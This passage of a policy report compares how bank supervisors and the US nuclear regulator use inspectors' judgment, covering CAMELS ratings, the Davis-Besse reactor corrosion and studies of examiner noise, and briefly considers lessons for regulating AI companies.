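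According to the table, nearly 99 percent of the written actions stayed secret. Liberty Street Economics notes that supervisors rely heavily on banks' confidential information and that many of their own actions are confidential too. The usual defence is that secrecy encourages candour. A manager will more readily hand over an embarrassing internal audit if it won't reach depositors, competitors or lawyers bringing a claim, and an examiner can be blunter in a private letter. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1992, when it held that a qualified legal privilege protects communications between banks and their examiners. Banks also have reason to want secrecy because news of a serious problem can itself set off a run.

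The argument is plausible but hard to test, because the admissions that secrecy encourages are also secret. Supervisors ask several people the same question, so they evidently don't rely on goodwill alone. Secrecy also makes it harder for a supervisor to earn a reputation for fairness, and it prevents the public from objecting if the supervisor goes easy on a careless bank.

### What a rating measures, and what it changes

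The best-known supervisory rating in American banking is CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each component and then give it an overall grade on the same scale, which is not a simple average. The bank's directors and senior managers learn the grades, but the public doesn't. (The Federal Reserve rates the parent companies of large banks separately.)

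Examiners can start from the accounts when they assess a bank's capital or earnings, but assessing its management takes much more judgment. Under the 1996 version of CAMELS, they consider how well the board oversees the bank, whether managers plan for new risks, whether the internal audits are good, and whether one person dominates. They also consider whether capable successors are available and how managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. The list is explicitly open-ended, so examiners can also consider things that nobody thought to include.

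Examiners are instructed to give the management component "special consideration" when they set the overall grade. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. Banks have complained that it counts for too much.

The overall grade guides how supervisors treat the bank. A bank rated 1 gives them no cause for concern, and their response to a bank rated 2 is "informal and limited". A bank rated 3 gets more than normal supervision and perhaps an enforcement action, though failure still looks unlikely. At 4, failure is a distinct possibility, and supervisors will usually need to take formal action. A bank rated 5 will probably fail without immediate outside help.

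The drop from 2 to 3 matters most to a bank in no danger of failing. Suppose examiners downgrade a profitable, well-capitalised bank because its managers have let too many problems linger. Its supervisors will at least expect a plan for improvement and will probably spend more time there. The bank will pay higher deposit insurance premiums, and it may need approval to change its directors or senior managers.

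The bank will also lose its legal status as "well managed", which requires an overall grade of 1 or 2. Banks with that status can make certain kinds of expansion without asking first, and since 1999 a commercial bank has needed that status to share a parent company with an investment bank. Any merger the bank has planned may stall too.

Supervisors also show their trust in banks with good grades by examining them less often, which is an awkward reward. Small banks in good condition can go eighteen months between full examinations instead of twelve. In September 2026, regulators estimated that a change in the law might let as many as 188 more community banks do so (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

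### How examiners gained their leverage

Early examiners had few of these tools. Tarullo uses Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta's history *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025) to explain how they managed. State governments began supervising banks in the early 1800s, decades before the federal Comptroller of the Currency did. The Comptroller's only legal remedy was to close a bank that had broken the statute, which required national banks, for example, to hold government bonds as backing for the notes they issued.

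Closing a bank over a modest breach could deprive the local economy of credit, so the Comptroller sometimes chose not to act on a known violation. This practice, called forbearance, also gave him influence. A bank that was open only because of his forbearance had good reason to listen when an examiner objected to something legal. The two federal agencies that Congress created later had similarly blunt tools. The Federal Reserve could refuse to lend to a bank that needed cash, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could revoke a bank's insurance.

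In 1966 and 1978, Congress added milder remedies that supervisors could threaten and carry out without destroying the bank. The 1978 legislation also called for uniform standards of examination, and the agencies adopted a common rating system the next year. In 1999, Congress wrote the ratings into its definition of "well managed", which gave an examiner's opinion automatic legal consequences.

The rules multiplied over the same decades. Until 1985, minimum capital ratios were only guidelines, and a bank that fell below them could expect supervisors to look more closely and judge whether the shortfall mattered. According to Tarullo, examiners' decisions together effectively determined how much risk American banks took in the 1960s. Detailed regulations now largely determine this. Supervisors have stronger powers than their predecessors, but neither Congress nor the agencies have explained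 how those powers should fit with the rules.

### Putting a price on judgment

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Every year its teams review each bank's business model, governance, risks to capital and risks to liquidity, and score the bank from 1 to 4. They then use this judgment to set an extra capital requirement for that bank, on top of the minimum that applies to all banks. The extra requirement is binding, and a bank that can't meet it faces limits on paying dividends.

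A supervisor's opinion of a bank's governance can therefore change how much capital the bank needs. For a bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets (its assets after adjusting for how risky each kind is), cutting the requirement by a quarter of a percentage point frees €500 million. This matters even to a bank that isn't planning a merger. The ECB can adjust the requirement by small amounts, whereas the American "well managed" test is pass or fail.

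The ECB publishes most of these requirements bank by bank, so investors can compare them, but it doesn't publish the scores or reasoning behind them. If secrecy encourages candour, publishing the requirements sacrifices some of that candour, but it also lets a bank with a low requirement cite it publicly. The system is still only as good as the supervisors' judgments, and a precise-looking number can make a rough judgment seem more certain than it is.

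### Rewards for effort and penalties for lapses

MRAs and formal orders deal only with lapses, and examiners have no equivalent notice for something done unusually well. These tools do reward quick repairs, because a bank that fixes a problem quickly avoids worse treatment. But a bank that prevented the problem gets no letter, which is the same result as for a bank whose problem the examiners missed.

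Supervisors can use ratings to credit good work, especially through the management component. But the most valuable legal benefits start at a grade of 2, and earning a 1 adds nothing to a bank's legal standing as "well managed". This resembles the prediction of MacLeod's model of subjective pay, in which the worst performers are singled out and everyone else is treated much the same. Levin's argument for a few levels with large consequences would support a sharp cutoff like this one. However, the cutoff gives a bank near the bottom of the 2s a strong reason to improve, but gives very little to a bank like Alder that is comfortably above it.

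Because approvals depend partly on grades, a poor grade hurts a bank with a merger pending more than it hurts one with no plans to expand. An AI developer may release several models a year, so a regulator with a say over releases would have this kind of leverage almost all the time.

Responsiveness to supervisors is the item on the CAMELS list that comes closest to rewarding candour and follow-through directly. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the agencies' ratings, proposed to drop it. Under the proposal, poor risk management would generally lead to a management grade of 3 or worse only if it resulted in material financial risk. The FFIEC expected banks to waste less effort on paperwork, but conceded in the Federal Register notice that managers might neglect practices that no longer affected their ratings, which is in effect the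 multitask problem. It expected the costs to be modest.

One critic objected that financial materiality is a lagging indicator and could displace examiners' forward-looking judgment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026). The objection is strong for the work that is hardest to measure, because a lack of good risk management often takes years to show up in a bank's accounts. The FFIEC (2026) announced a final version of the rating system on 4 December that keeps the focus on material risks. Examiners at the Comptroller's office will keep using the old system until their agency adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

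## What do resident inspectors add at nuclear plants, and why did the regulator limit their judgment?

In 2000, about 25 years before the bank regulators rewrote their ratings, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) narrowed its inspectors' discretion. It stopped grading power plants on its staff's overall impressions and began grading them mainly on estimates of risk. It kept its inspectors inside the plants, so its history allows a rough comparison of two ways to use what inspectors see there.

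### Life as a resident

NRC inspectors originally travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and writing up their visits, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In a trial that began in 1974, two inspectors moved close to the plants and covered four sites between them. The commissioners approved the idea in 1977 and started with 20 sites.

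The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, when a reactor core in Pennsylvania partly melted, first slowed the programme and then enlarged it. According to NRC figures from the time, the agency had wanted 49 inspectors in place by that September but had only 40, partly because it had diverted staff to the accident. It planned to have 157 a year later. By 1981 every operating site had a resident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

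Resident inspectors are permanently based at the plant. In 2022 the NRC had about 150 of them, with at least two at each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They also check that the plant is fixing the problems it has recorded. NRC regulations have long required plants to give residents an office and the same prompt access as regular employees.

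Resident inspectors usually live in the community around the plant, so the NRC tries to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years, must disclose any existing relationships with its staff, and are supposed to avoid social events that plant employees attend.

There is some evidence that inspectors who are at a plant every day find problems that visiting teams miss. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reviewed ten years of findings about how plants identify and fix their own problems. Of 972 findings, 12 were serious enough to count against a plant's standing, and none of those 12 came from the special teams that visited every two years. The agency's staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to catch serious problems in their everyday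 work. However, residents also put in far more hours, and the staff were using the figures to argue for dropping the team visits. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

### From report cards to colours

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC gave plants letter grades twice a year. The lowest grade was a C, which meant acceptable, and Three Mile Island received Bs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

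After the accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 18 to 24 months, officials graded each plant in four to seven broad areas, largely by judgment. Senior managers also kept a "watch list" of troubled plants and formally recognized superior ones.

By the late 1990s the agency's staff had lost confidence in this approach. In NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (1999), they called the agency's oversight "frequently subjective" and complained that outsiders sometimes could neither follow nor predict its actions. Critics of the industry disliked SALP too. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, argued that the assessment areas were so broad and the assessment periods so long that it was easy to pick a few examples to support an existing view.

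The NRC's staff criticized the use of judgment for its lack of consistency and transparency, which matter a great deal to a company that has to plan around its regulator. The staff did not argue that judgment had made plants more dangerous. In the same 1999 paper, they wrote that plants had run safely for ten years, that performance had improved, and that successful oversight deserved part of the credit.

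The NRC suspended SALP in late 1998, tried out a replacement at nine plants and adopted it everywhere in April 2000. Subjective judgments were meant to be "not central features" of the new Reactor Oversight Process, according to NRC's *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel*. NRC staff also proposed ending both the watch list and the recognition of superior performers in *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process* (1999). The best grade under the new system is green, which means only that performance is acceptable, so a nuclear equivalent of Alder could earn nothing more by performing better than that.

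### How a finding becomes a colour

Suppose a resident inspector notices that a maintenance crew left a valve closed, so that for three weeks an emergency pump would not have worked. The case then goes through several steps.

1. The inspector decides whether the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure.
2. The inspector decides whether the problem is more than minor. The plant has to correct minor problems too, but they normally stay out of the inspection report.
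3. The inspector assigns the problem to one of seven "cornerstones" of safety. The pump belongs under the systems that limit an accident once it has started.
4. A set of screening questions sorts the finding. If it clearly has very low significance, it is green. Otherwise analysts estimate how much it raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million per year is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything more is red.
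5. The NRC combines the colour with the plant's performance indicators, which are statistics that the plant reports about itself, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. These have colours as well, and a white indicator is meant to be as serious as a white finding.
6. A table called the action matrix sets the response. A plant with only green results gets the standard "baseline" inspections. A white result typically brings an extra inspection of the cause, a yellow one a broader inspection, and a red one a broader inspection still. In the last column, the NRC no longer lets the plant operate.

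Suppose, using invented numbers, that running without the pump for a whole year would raise the chance of core damage by 5 in 100,000. Three weeks without it would raise the chance by about 3 in a million, so the finding is white. If the crew had found the valve after one week, the increase would have been just under one in a million and the finding would have been green, even though the crew was just as careless. The colour measures how much the mistake raised the risk, which two analysts using the same risk model can more or less agree on, but it is a poor measure of the crew's diligence.

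A plant's main incentive is how much attention it gets from inspectors. The 1999 plan relied on the action matrix instead of fines, which the NRC reserved mostly for actual harm, deliberate violations and interference with its oversight. The colours are public, unlike a bank's supervisory rating.

Inspectors still used their judgment mainly in the second step, and that step caused problems. The NRC's regions recorded very different numbers of green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but in 2026 NRC staff still thought inspectors could interpret the questions differently.

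People who commented on the plan in 1999 worried instead about a plant with many small problems that together were a sign of something worse, though none was serious enough to change a colour. The staff replied that researchers were studying whether they could measure the combined risk.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube that passed through the lid of the reactor vessel. When they withdrew their machine, the tube tipped sideways, although more than six inches of steel should have been holding it. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge.

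If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way (GAO, *Nuclear Regulation*, 2004). The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

Davis-Besse had received only green ratings since the new system began. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources. The plant had historically leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute, and after a repair in 1999 the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25, well above normal but far below the limit. Tests had already shown that leaks too small for the plant's instruments to measure could corrode steel at around four inches a year. Some people at the NRC knew of those results, but most did not.

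The resident inspectors had much better information than the indicators provided. Acid kept settling on the air coolers in the reactor building, and the plant had to clean them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters that normally lasted a month sometimes clogged within a day. The filters also collected fine rust particles, a sign that steel somewhere was corroding. The residents' supervisor recorded many of these symptoms in a daily logbook and regularly raised them at the regional office's staff meetings for about three years.

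In the spring of 2000, the senior resident learned that there was acid on the lid itself. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says he neither told his supervisor nor followed it up. He trusted the plant's corrosion programme because he had reviewed it favourably. He remembered white crystals that didn't seem important, but the plant's report described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits.

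The residents had access to the signs, but they didn't know that this combination of acid, rust and leakage could mean a corroding lid. Inspectors can observe a problem only if they know what its signs mean. The NRC had specialists who might have recognised this one, but nobody told them about the signs because nobody thought the signs were important.

The new system made this somewhat worse. In 1999, inspectors had discussed the leakage or its symptoms in five inspection reports in a row. After April 2000, they could write up only issues that were more than minor, and because the leak was below the limit, it no longer appeared in the reports. The NRC had also abolished "regional initiative" inspections, which regional offices could choose to use to look into suspected weaknesses.

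The colours were only partly to blame for the failure, though. The corrosion began under SALP, when officials were free to use their judgment, and they consistently judged Davis-Besse a good performer. One of the 1999 reports dismissed the rust and clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel". Because of its good reputation, the plant then received the reward for good work, which was fewer inspections and fewer questions, even though it hadn't earned it. Meanwhile, the short-staffed regional office concentrated on plants it considered worse.

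Paper audits did no better. The crew had stopped cleaning the lid with acid still on it, partly to keep to the reactor's restart schedule, yet the plant's own quality auditors praised its engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning it. The auditors had read a report about the cleaning but hadn't looked at the lid, the work or the videotapes.

In the autumn of 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to a compromise date in mid-February. GAO found that the agency had no guidance for such a decision and had poorly documented its reasons. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level it normally accepts. Having a numerical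 estimate didn't remove officials' discretion, because they could still decide to tolerate the risk.

### What the NRC changed, and what it refused to change

The NRC's task force concluded that the event had been preventable and made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on the shutdown and restart preparations, and replaced the plant's management. The NRC let the reactor restart in March 2004, on condition that the company commission annual independent assessments of its safety culture for five years.

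Safety culture means the attitudes and habits that lead an organisation to give safety problems the attention they deserve. At Davis-Besse it had been deteriorating for years in ways that no indicator covered. The number of engineers fell by 44 percent between 1991 and 2001, and for about a decade managers put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost.

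GAO wanted the NRC to develop a way to spot such decline early. The NRC refused, saying that getting involved in those aspects of a plant's operations would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that it was asking the agency to analyse changes in a company's approach to safety, not to tell the company how to run the plant.

The NRC later found a more limited way to take culture into account. Since 2006, inspectors have labelled findings with their underlying cause where possible, such as poor decision-making or a failure to fix known problems. If the same label recurs, the NRC raises it with the plant as a "cross-cutting issue", and it can ask a plant with serious problems to have its culture assessed. The NRC doesn't give the culture itself a colour rating, and a cross-cutting issue alone doesn't move a plant along the action matrix.

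### The industry's private grades

American nuclear plants have a second set of inspectors, who rely on judgment much more openly. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners fund. INPO sends teams of experienced operators, many of them from other companies, to evaluate each plant against standards higher than the law requires. It gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5.

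The owners have good reason to care about one another's grades. Under federal law, if one plant has a severe accident, the owners of all the others must help pay the compensation. A serious accident anywhere could also turn the public against every reactor in the country. Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) for this situation, and he credits the industry's self-regulation with a surprising success in transforming safety.

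Grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. The blogger Devanney, who admires INPO and scorns the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Unlike the NRC's colours, a premium that depends on the grade can reward a plant for being very good instead of merely acceptable.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement since 1979 INPO caused, because the NRC was sending resident inspectors to every plant in the same period and the owners were learning from experience. INPO can't shut down a reactor, but the NRC can, which probably gives INPO's criticism more weight. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether its evaluators go easy on their colleagues.

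So judgment remained part of US nuclear oversight after 2000. The public regulator, the NRC, came to depend more on measured risk, while the industry's own body kept giving private opinions. The two work together under a formal agreement, which the NRC plans to review after 2028.

### Fewer hours, same residents

The NRC is cutting back its inspections. A 2024 law required it to look for ways to improve its oversight, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". In March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest changes to the oversight system since it began.

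Baseline inspections at a typical site required about 2,165 hours a year in 2000 and 2,018 before the cuts. The staff's plan reduced them to 1,245, a fall of 38 percent. The commissioners cut engineering inspections further. These had averaged 280 hours a year, and the staff had proposed 175, but NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) calls for 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. The commissioners did keep a smaller version of the team visits that the staff had wanted to drop.

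The case for inspecting less is reasonable, because over 25 years the yearly number of events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60 percent and unplanned shutdowns roughly halved. But the regulator's staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of decline.

Each site keeps at least two residents. Their own routine inspections shrink by 232 hours a year, and they take over some work from regional specialists. Davis-Besse is a reason to worry about that shift, because its residents had plenty of access but too little specialist knowledge. The commissioners have ordered more training for residents. The staff also recommended spending fewer hours checking for boric acid corrosion, which ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

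The new rules for recording findings may matter more than the change in inspection hours. A problem now generally counts as more than minor only if it had some actual impact, such as putting safety equipment out of action. If it only might make the plant less reliable in future, it is minor. Plants must still correct minor problems, but these will normally stay out of the public reports, as the leak at Davis-Besse did after 2000. Fewer findings also mean fewer labels for detecting a weak safety culture, which the NRC staff listed as a drawback. The paper records a formal dissent about this change, but the agency has not published the dissent. The paper's sign-off sheet lists Region III, the office responsible for Davis-Besse, as not concurring.

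The NRC is also giving up some of its independent checks. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security and will instead observe as the plants run them. The agency as a whole had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. The commissioners describe its focus as shifting "from oversight to licensing".

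The NRC's independence from the White House has also weakened. An executive order of February 2025 made independent agencies submit their significant regulations for White House review, and Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners that June. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. It is too early to tell what that effect will be, and the NRC aims to finish its own review of the new inspection programme by December 2028.

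### What depends on having a reactor

Some of this would be hard to copy at an AI company. A resident can learn a lot by walking around a nuclear plant because it is in one place, changes slowly and shows physical signs of neglect. At Alder, the equivalent of rust on a filter would be an odd passage in a test transcript or a worried message between engineers, so an inspector would need access to the company's computer systems more than a desk in its building. Inspectors also had four years to notice the corrosion at Davis-Besse, whereas Alder might replace its model within months.

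The colours depend even more on the technology. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage because they know how a reactor's parts fit together and have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail at about a hundred broadly similar reactors. Nobody can calculate how much Alder raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by leaving a safeguard off for a month, so a threshold of one in a million would be meaningless. An AI regulator could count incidents or missed tests, but it couldn't yet convert them into a common measure of risk. It would have to rely on the kind of judgment that the NRC found too subjective in the 1990s, without the NRC's decades of experience.

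Limits on how long inspectors stay at a plant and whom they befriend don't depend on the technology, and neither does the practice of recording small anomalies and sending them to a specialist who might recognise a pattern. The regional office responsible for Davis-Besse had three years of such notes in its logbook, but no specialist was reading them.

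## Does supervisory judgment change what firms do?

The NRC limited its inspectors' judgment without arguing that their judgment had made plants less safe. Economists have tested supervision more directly, mostly on banks, and have good evidence that firms behave differently when supervisors pay attention to them. The evidence that a supervisor's judgment works better than a fixed rule is mixed, and hardly anyone has tested whether judgment leads firms to do work that no metric captures.

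Evidence for the first of these claims does not establish the last. If Birch runs its required tests more carefully after a supervisor arrives, supervision has had an effect, but an inspector with a checklist might have had the same one. The case for judgment is stronger if the supervisor catches problems that the checklist would miss. The original argument for discretionary supervision goes further and requires Birch to start reading the odd transcripts, as Alder does, because it expects the supervisor to notice.

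### An office that lost its supervisors

In September 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas. In five states, it supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which had traditionally made home loans. The move was rushed and the relocation packages were meagre, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division quit. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. The bank's successors would consider three thrifts per supervisor normal.

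Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment. The main official reason for it was that Dallas was easier to reach, which had nothing to do with how risky the thrifts were. Federally chartered thrifts faced the same rules across the country, so the economists could separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

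The people who quit were the supervisors, whose work required judgment. They assessed the thrifts' loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to fix the problems they found. A separate staff of examiners checked the thrifts' books for technical violations and had no authority to question what a loan was worth.

Kandrac and Schlusche found that after the supervisors left, risky property lending as a share of assets grew by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more at the district's thrifts than at thrifts elsewhere, depending on the statistical controls. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points. On a strict measure, the average American thrift then had capital worth less than 1 percent of its assets, so losing a seventh of those extra loans would have wiped out that capital. The district's thrifts became more likely to fail, and their failures cost the public more.

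Oil probably doesn't explain the extra risk-taking, although the district included Texas and Louisiana. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, and leaving out Texas barely changed the results. Similar commercial banks in the same region, which had different supervisors, showed no such pattern.

This is strong evidence that supervision changes what firms do, but weaker evidence that supervisory judgment does. Routine examinations also fell by 28 percent, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day, so thrifts were less likely to get caught breaking ordinary rules. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), attributes the extra risk to the loss of both supervision and examination. It also compares normal supervision with almost none, which is of limited use to an agency deciding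 whether to hire a few more people.

The end of the episode does not fit the theory well. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort, and the district's thrifts stopped adding extra risk. The visiting staff lacked the informal knowledge that supervisors are supposed to gain by staying close to a firm. They did bring many enforcement actions, so fear of punishment may have been enough. Kandrac and Schlusche suggest that visitors with more inside knowledge might have achieved more.

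### More hours and stricter agencies

Smaller differences in supervision also seem to matter. Two American banks of the same size can get different amounts of attention because one is among the five largest in its Federal Reserve district and the other is in a district with at least five larger banks. According to an estimate on Liberty Street Economics (2016), the top five get 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similar banks outside the top five.

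*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched the five largest banks in each region with comparable banks elsewhere. The banks that received more supervisory attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They didn't grow more slowly or earn less, so the extra safety seems to have done little harm to their business. The comparison depends on a bank's rank affecting its behavior only through supervision, but a bank that dominates its region might be more cautious for other reasons. Hours are also a crude measure of supervision, because an hour spent checking a ratio counts the same as an hour spent questioning a risk manager.

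Another test came after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and the thrifts it regulated moved to stricter supervisors. These thrifts were about a tenth of all US banks and thrifts by Granja and Leuz's count. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) found that they increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent on average after the move. The increase came mainly from well-capitalized thrifts, and especially from those that changed their management practices after the switch. Granja and Leuz conclude that strict supervisors can prompt a bank to fix the way it is run, as well as force it to admit its losses.

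*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with a high degree of accuracy, and that stricter supervision during the financial crisis made banks recognise more of their losses. This supports the idea that insiders can observe things worth acting on, although picking out a failing bank is probably easier than telling a diligent bank from a careless one when both look healthy, as Alder and Birch would.

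### The luck of the examiner

If firms respond to supervisors' opinions, it matters how much those opinions depend on who the supervisor is. Many state-chartered American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a schedule set by law, so researchers can compare two agencies' views of the same bank under the same rules. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that the states then reversed some of the downgrades.

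The stricter view seems to have contained useful information. Banks that states treated more leniently were more likely to end up in severe distress, according to a 2013 version of the paper. The economists attribute the difference in leniency to the states' greater concern for their local economies and to differences in staff and money. Their main sample was limited to banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

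Examiners also differ within the same agency. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. They predicted each bank's rating from its accounts and from the state and quarter of the examination, then measured how far the examiner's rating was from the prediction. Banks in the sample rotated among examiners, so a tough examiner shouldn't consistently get worse banks. If one examiner's ratings are always harsher, the examiner is probably the reason.

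They estimate that a bank that would otherwise earn a satisfactory 2 has a 4.2 percent chance at each examination of getting an unsatisfactory grade because of which examiner it is assigned. If that chance were independent from year to year, such a bank would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one undeserved unsatisfactory grade in ten annual examinations. A further 5 percent of these banks get a 1 because their examiner is lenient, and so receive less scrutiny than they should.

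The bad grades have large effects even when the bank did nothing to earn them. One extra point of harshness that comes purely from the examiner raises a bank's capital ratio by an amount equal to 24 percent of the typical bank's ratio. It also sharply reduces loan growth within a year, and both effects last for up to three years. Banks in states with less predictable examiners hold more capital and lend more cautiously to begin with, apparently as insurance against a harsh examiner. (That last finding is only suggestive, since those states may differ in other ways.)

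So a firm's response to a rating is poor evidence that the rating was right. This is a problem for the more favourable view of examiners' judgment in *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), which used 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. Public data and the company's previous rating explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings, and the economists argue that much of the remainder reflects what examiners learned privately.

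Their best evidence is that ratings departed further from the prediction when examiners had better access. The average departure was 0.219 of a grade. It was about 15 percent smaller when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles from the company, and about 12 percent smaller when the examination was done off site. It was also smaller for companies with publicly traded shares, which outsiders already know a good deal about. The effect of distance remained when the economists looked only at companies that had changed examiners.

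That pattern fits the theory that insiders can observe things outsiders can't, but a larger departure isn't necessarily more accurate. An examiner who works nearby may have heard something important, or may have come to like the managers. Beyhaghi and colleagues also report that a rating one grade harsher than predicted preceded a 5.9 percent fall in assets and a rise in capital. But a company would react to a mistaken rating too, because it has the same consequences as a correct one.

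Lenient ratings are more revealing. When a company got a grade one point better than predicted, its bad loans later rose by 0.1 percentage points as a share of assets, against an average of 1.3 percent. If examiners had been lenient because they saw something reassuring, bad loans shouldn't have risen. Either the leniency was a mistake or it encouraged the company to take more risk.

Examiners' standards also shift over time. Ratings were 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted at one point during the global financial crisis, and 0.08 harsher in 2014, after Congress had tightened the law. They became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. Beyhaghi and colleagues describe this as supervisors relaxing in good times and tightening after bad ones. But their most lenient estimate comes from the crisis itself, when banks' accounts were deteriorating quickly. They used one formula for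 all 19 years, and acknowledge that this could produce such swings if the accounts meant something different in a crisis. They also tested whether the effects of access were stable over time and found that the effect of distance was, but this doesn't fully settle whether the swings in average strictness are real.

Inconsistent standards would weaken Alder's incentive even if the supervisor were right on average, because Alder would do the work this year without knowing whether next year's examiner would be strict or care about the same things.

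### Judgment against a formula

To test whether judgment beats a rule, researchers need to know what the rule would have done. For bank ratings, the natural comparison is a formula that predicts trouble from a bank's accounts. But a harsh rating can make a bank safer, so a correct warning may look like a false alarm a year later. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by looking at loans the bank had already made when the examiner arrived, because a rating has little short-run effect on whether those borrowers repay.

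The examiners' ratings beat a simple formula, because the part of the ratings that the accounts couldn't explain helped to predict which loans would go bad. But examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues, which suggests that much of their extra discretion was noise. The revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise*, adds a comparison with machine learning models, which made better narrow forecasts than the examiners' ratings but couldn't reproduce the ratings.

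When examiners grade a bank overall, they give about half the weight to their opinion of its management, the most subjective of the six CAMELS components, and they disagree about how much the others should count. When the economists combined the same six grades with more uniform weights, the resulting grade predicted loan performance better than the examiners' own overall grade. The economists recommend moderate limits on discretion, similar to the sentencing guidelines that constrain American judges.

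An AI regulator could copy this by letting supervisors grade how well Alder investigates odd results, while fixing in advance how much that grade counts. But firms may neglect whatever counts for less, so the weights that best predict trouble may not be the ones that best motivate firms, and a forecasting test can't show whether they are.

Studies of pollution test a different use of discretion, which is choosing which firms to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group among 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but the extra inspections were assigned at random.

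Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, according to an early version of the paper, but the extra inspections only slightly improved compliance with the pollution limits. The researchers suspected that random visits wasted time on plants that weren't very dirty. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

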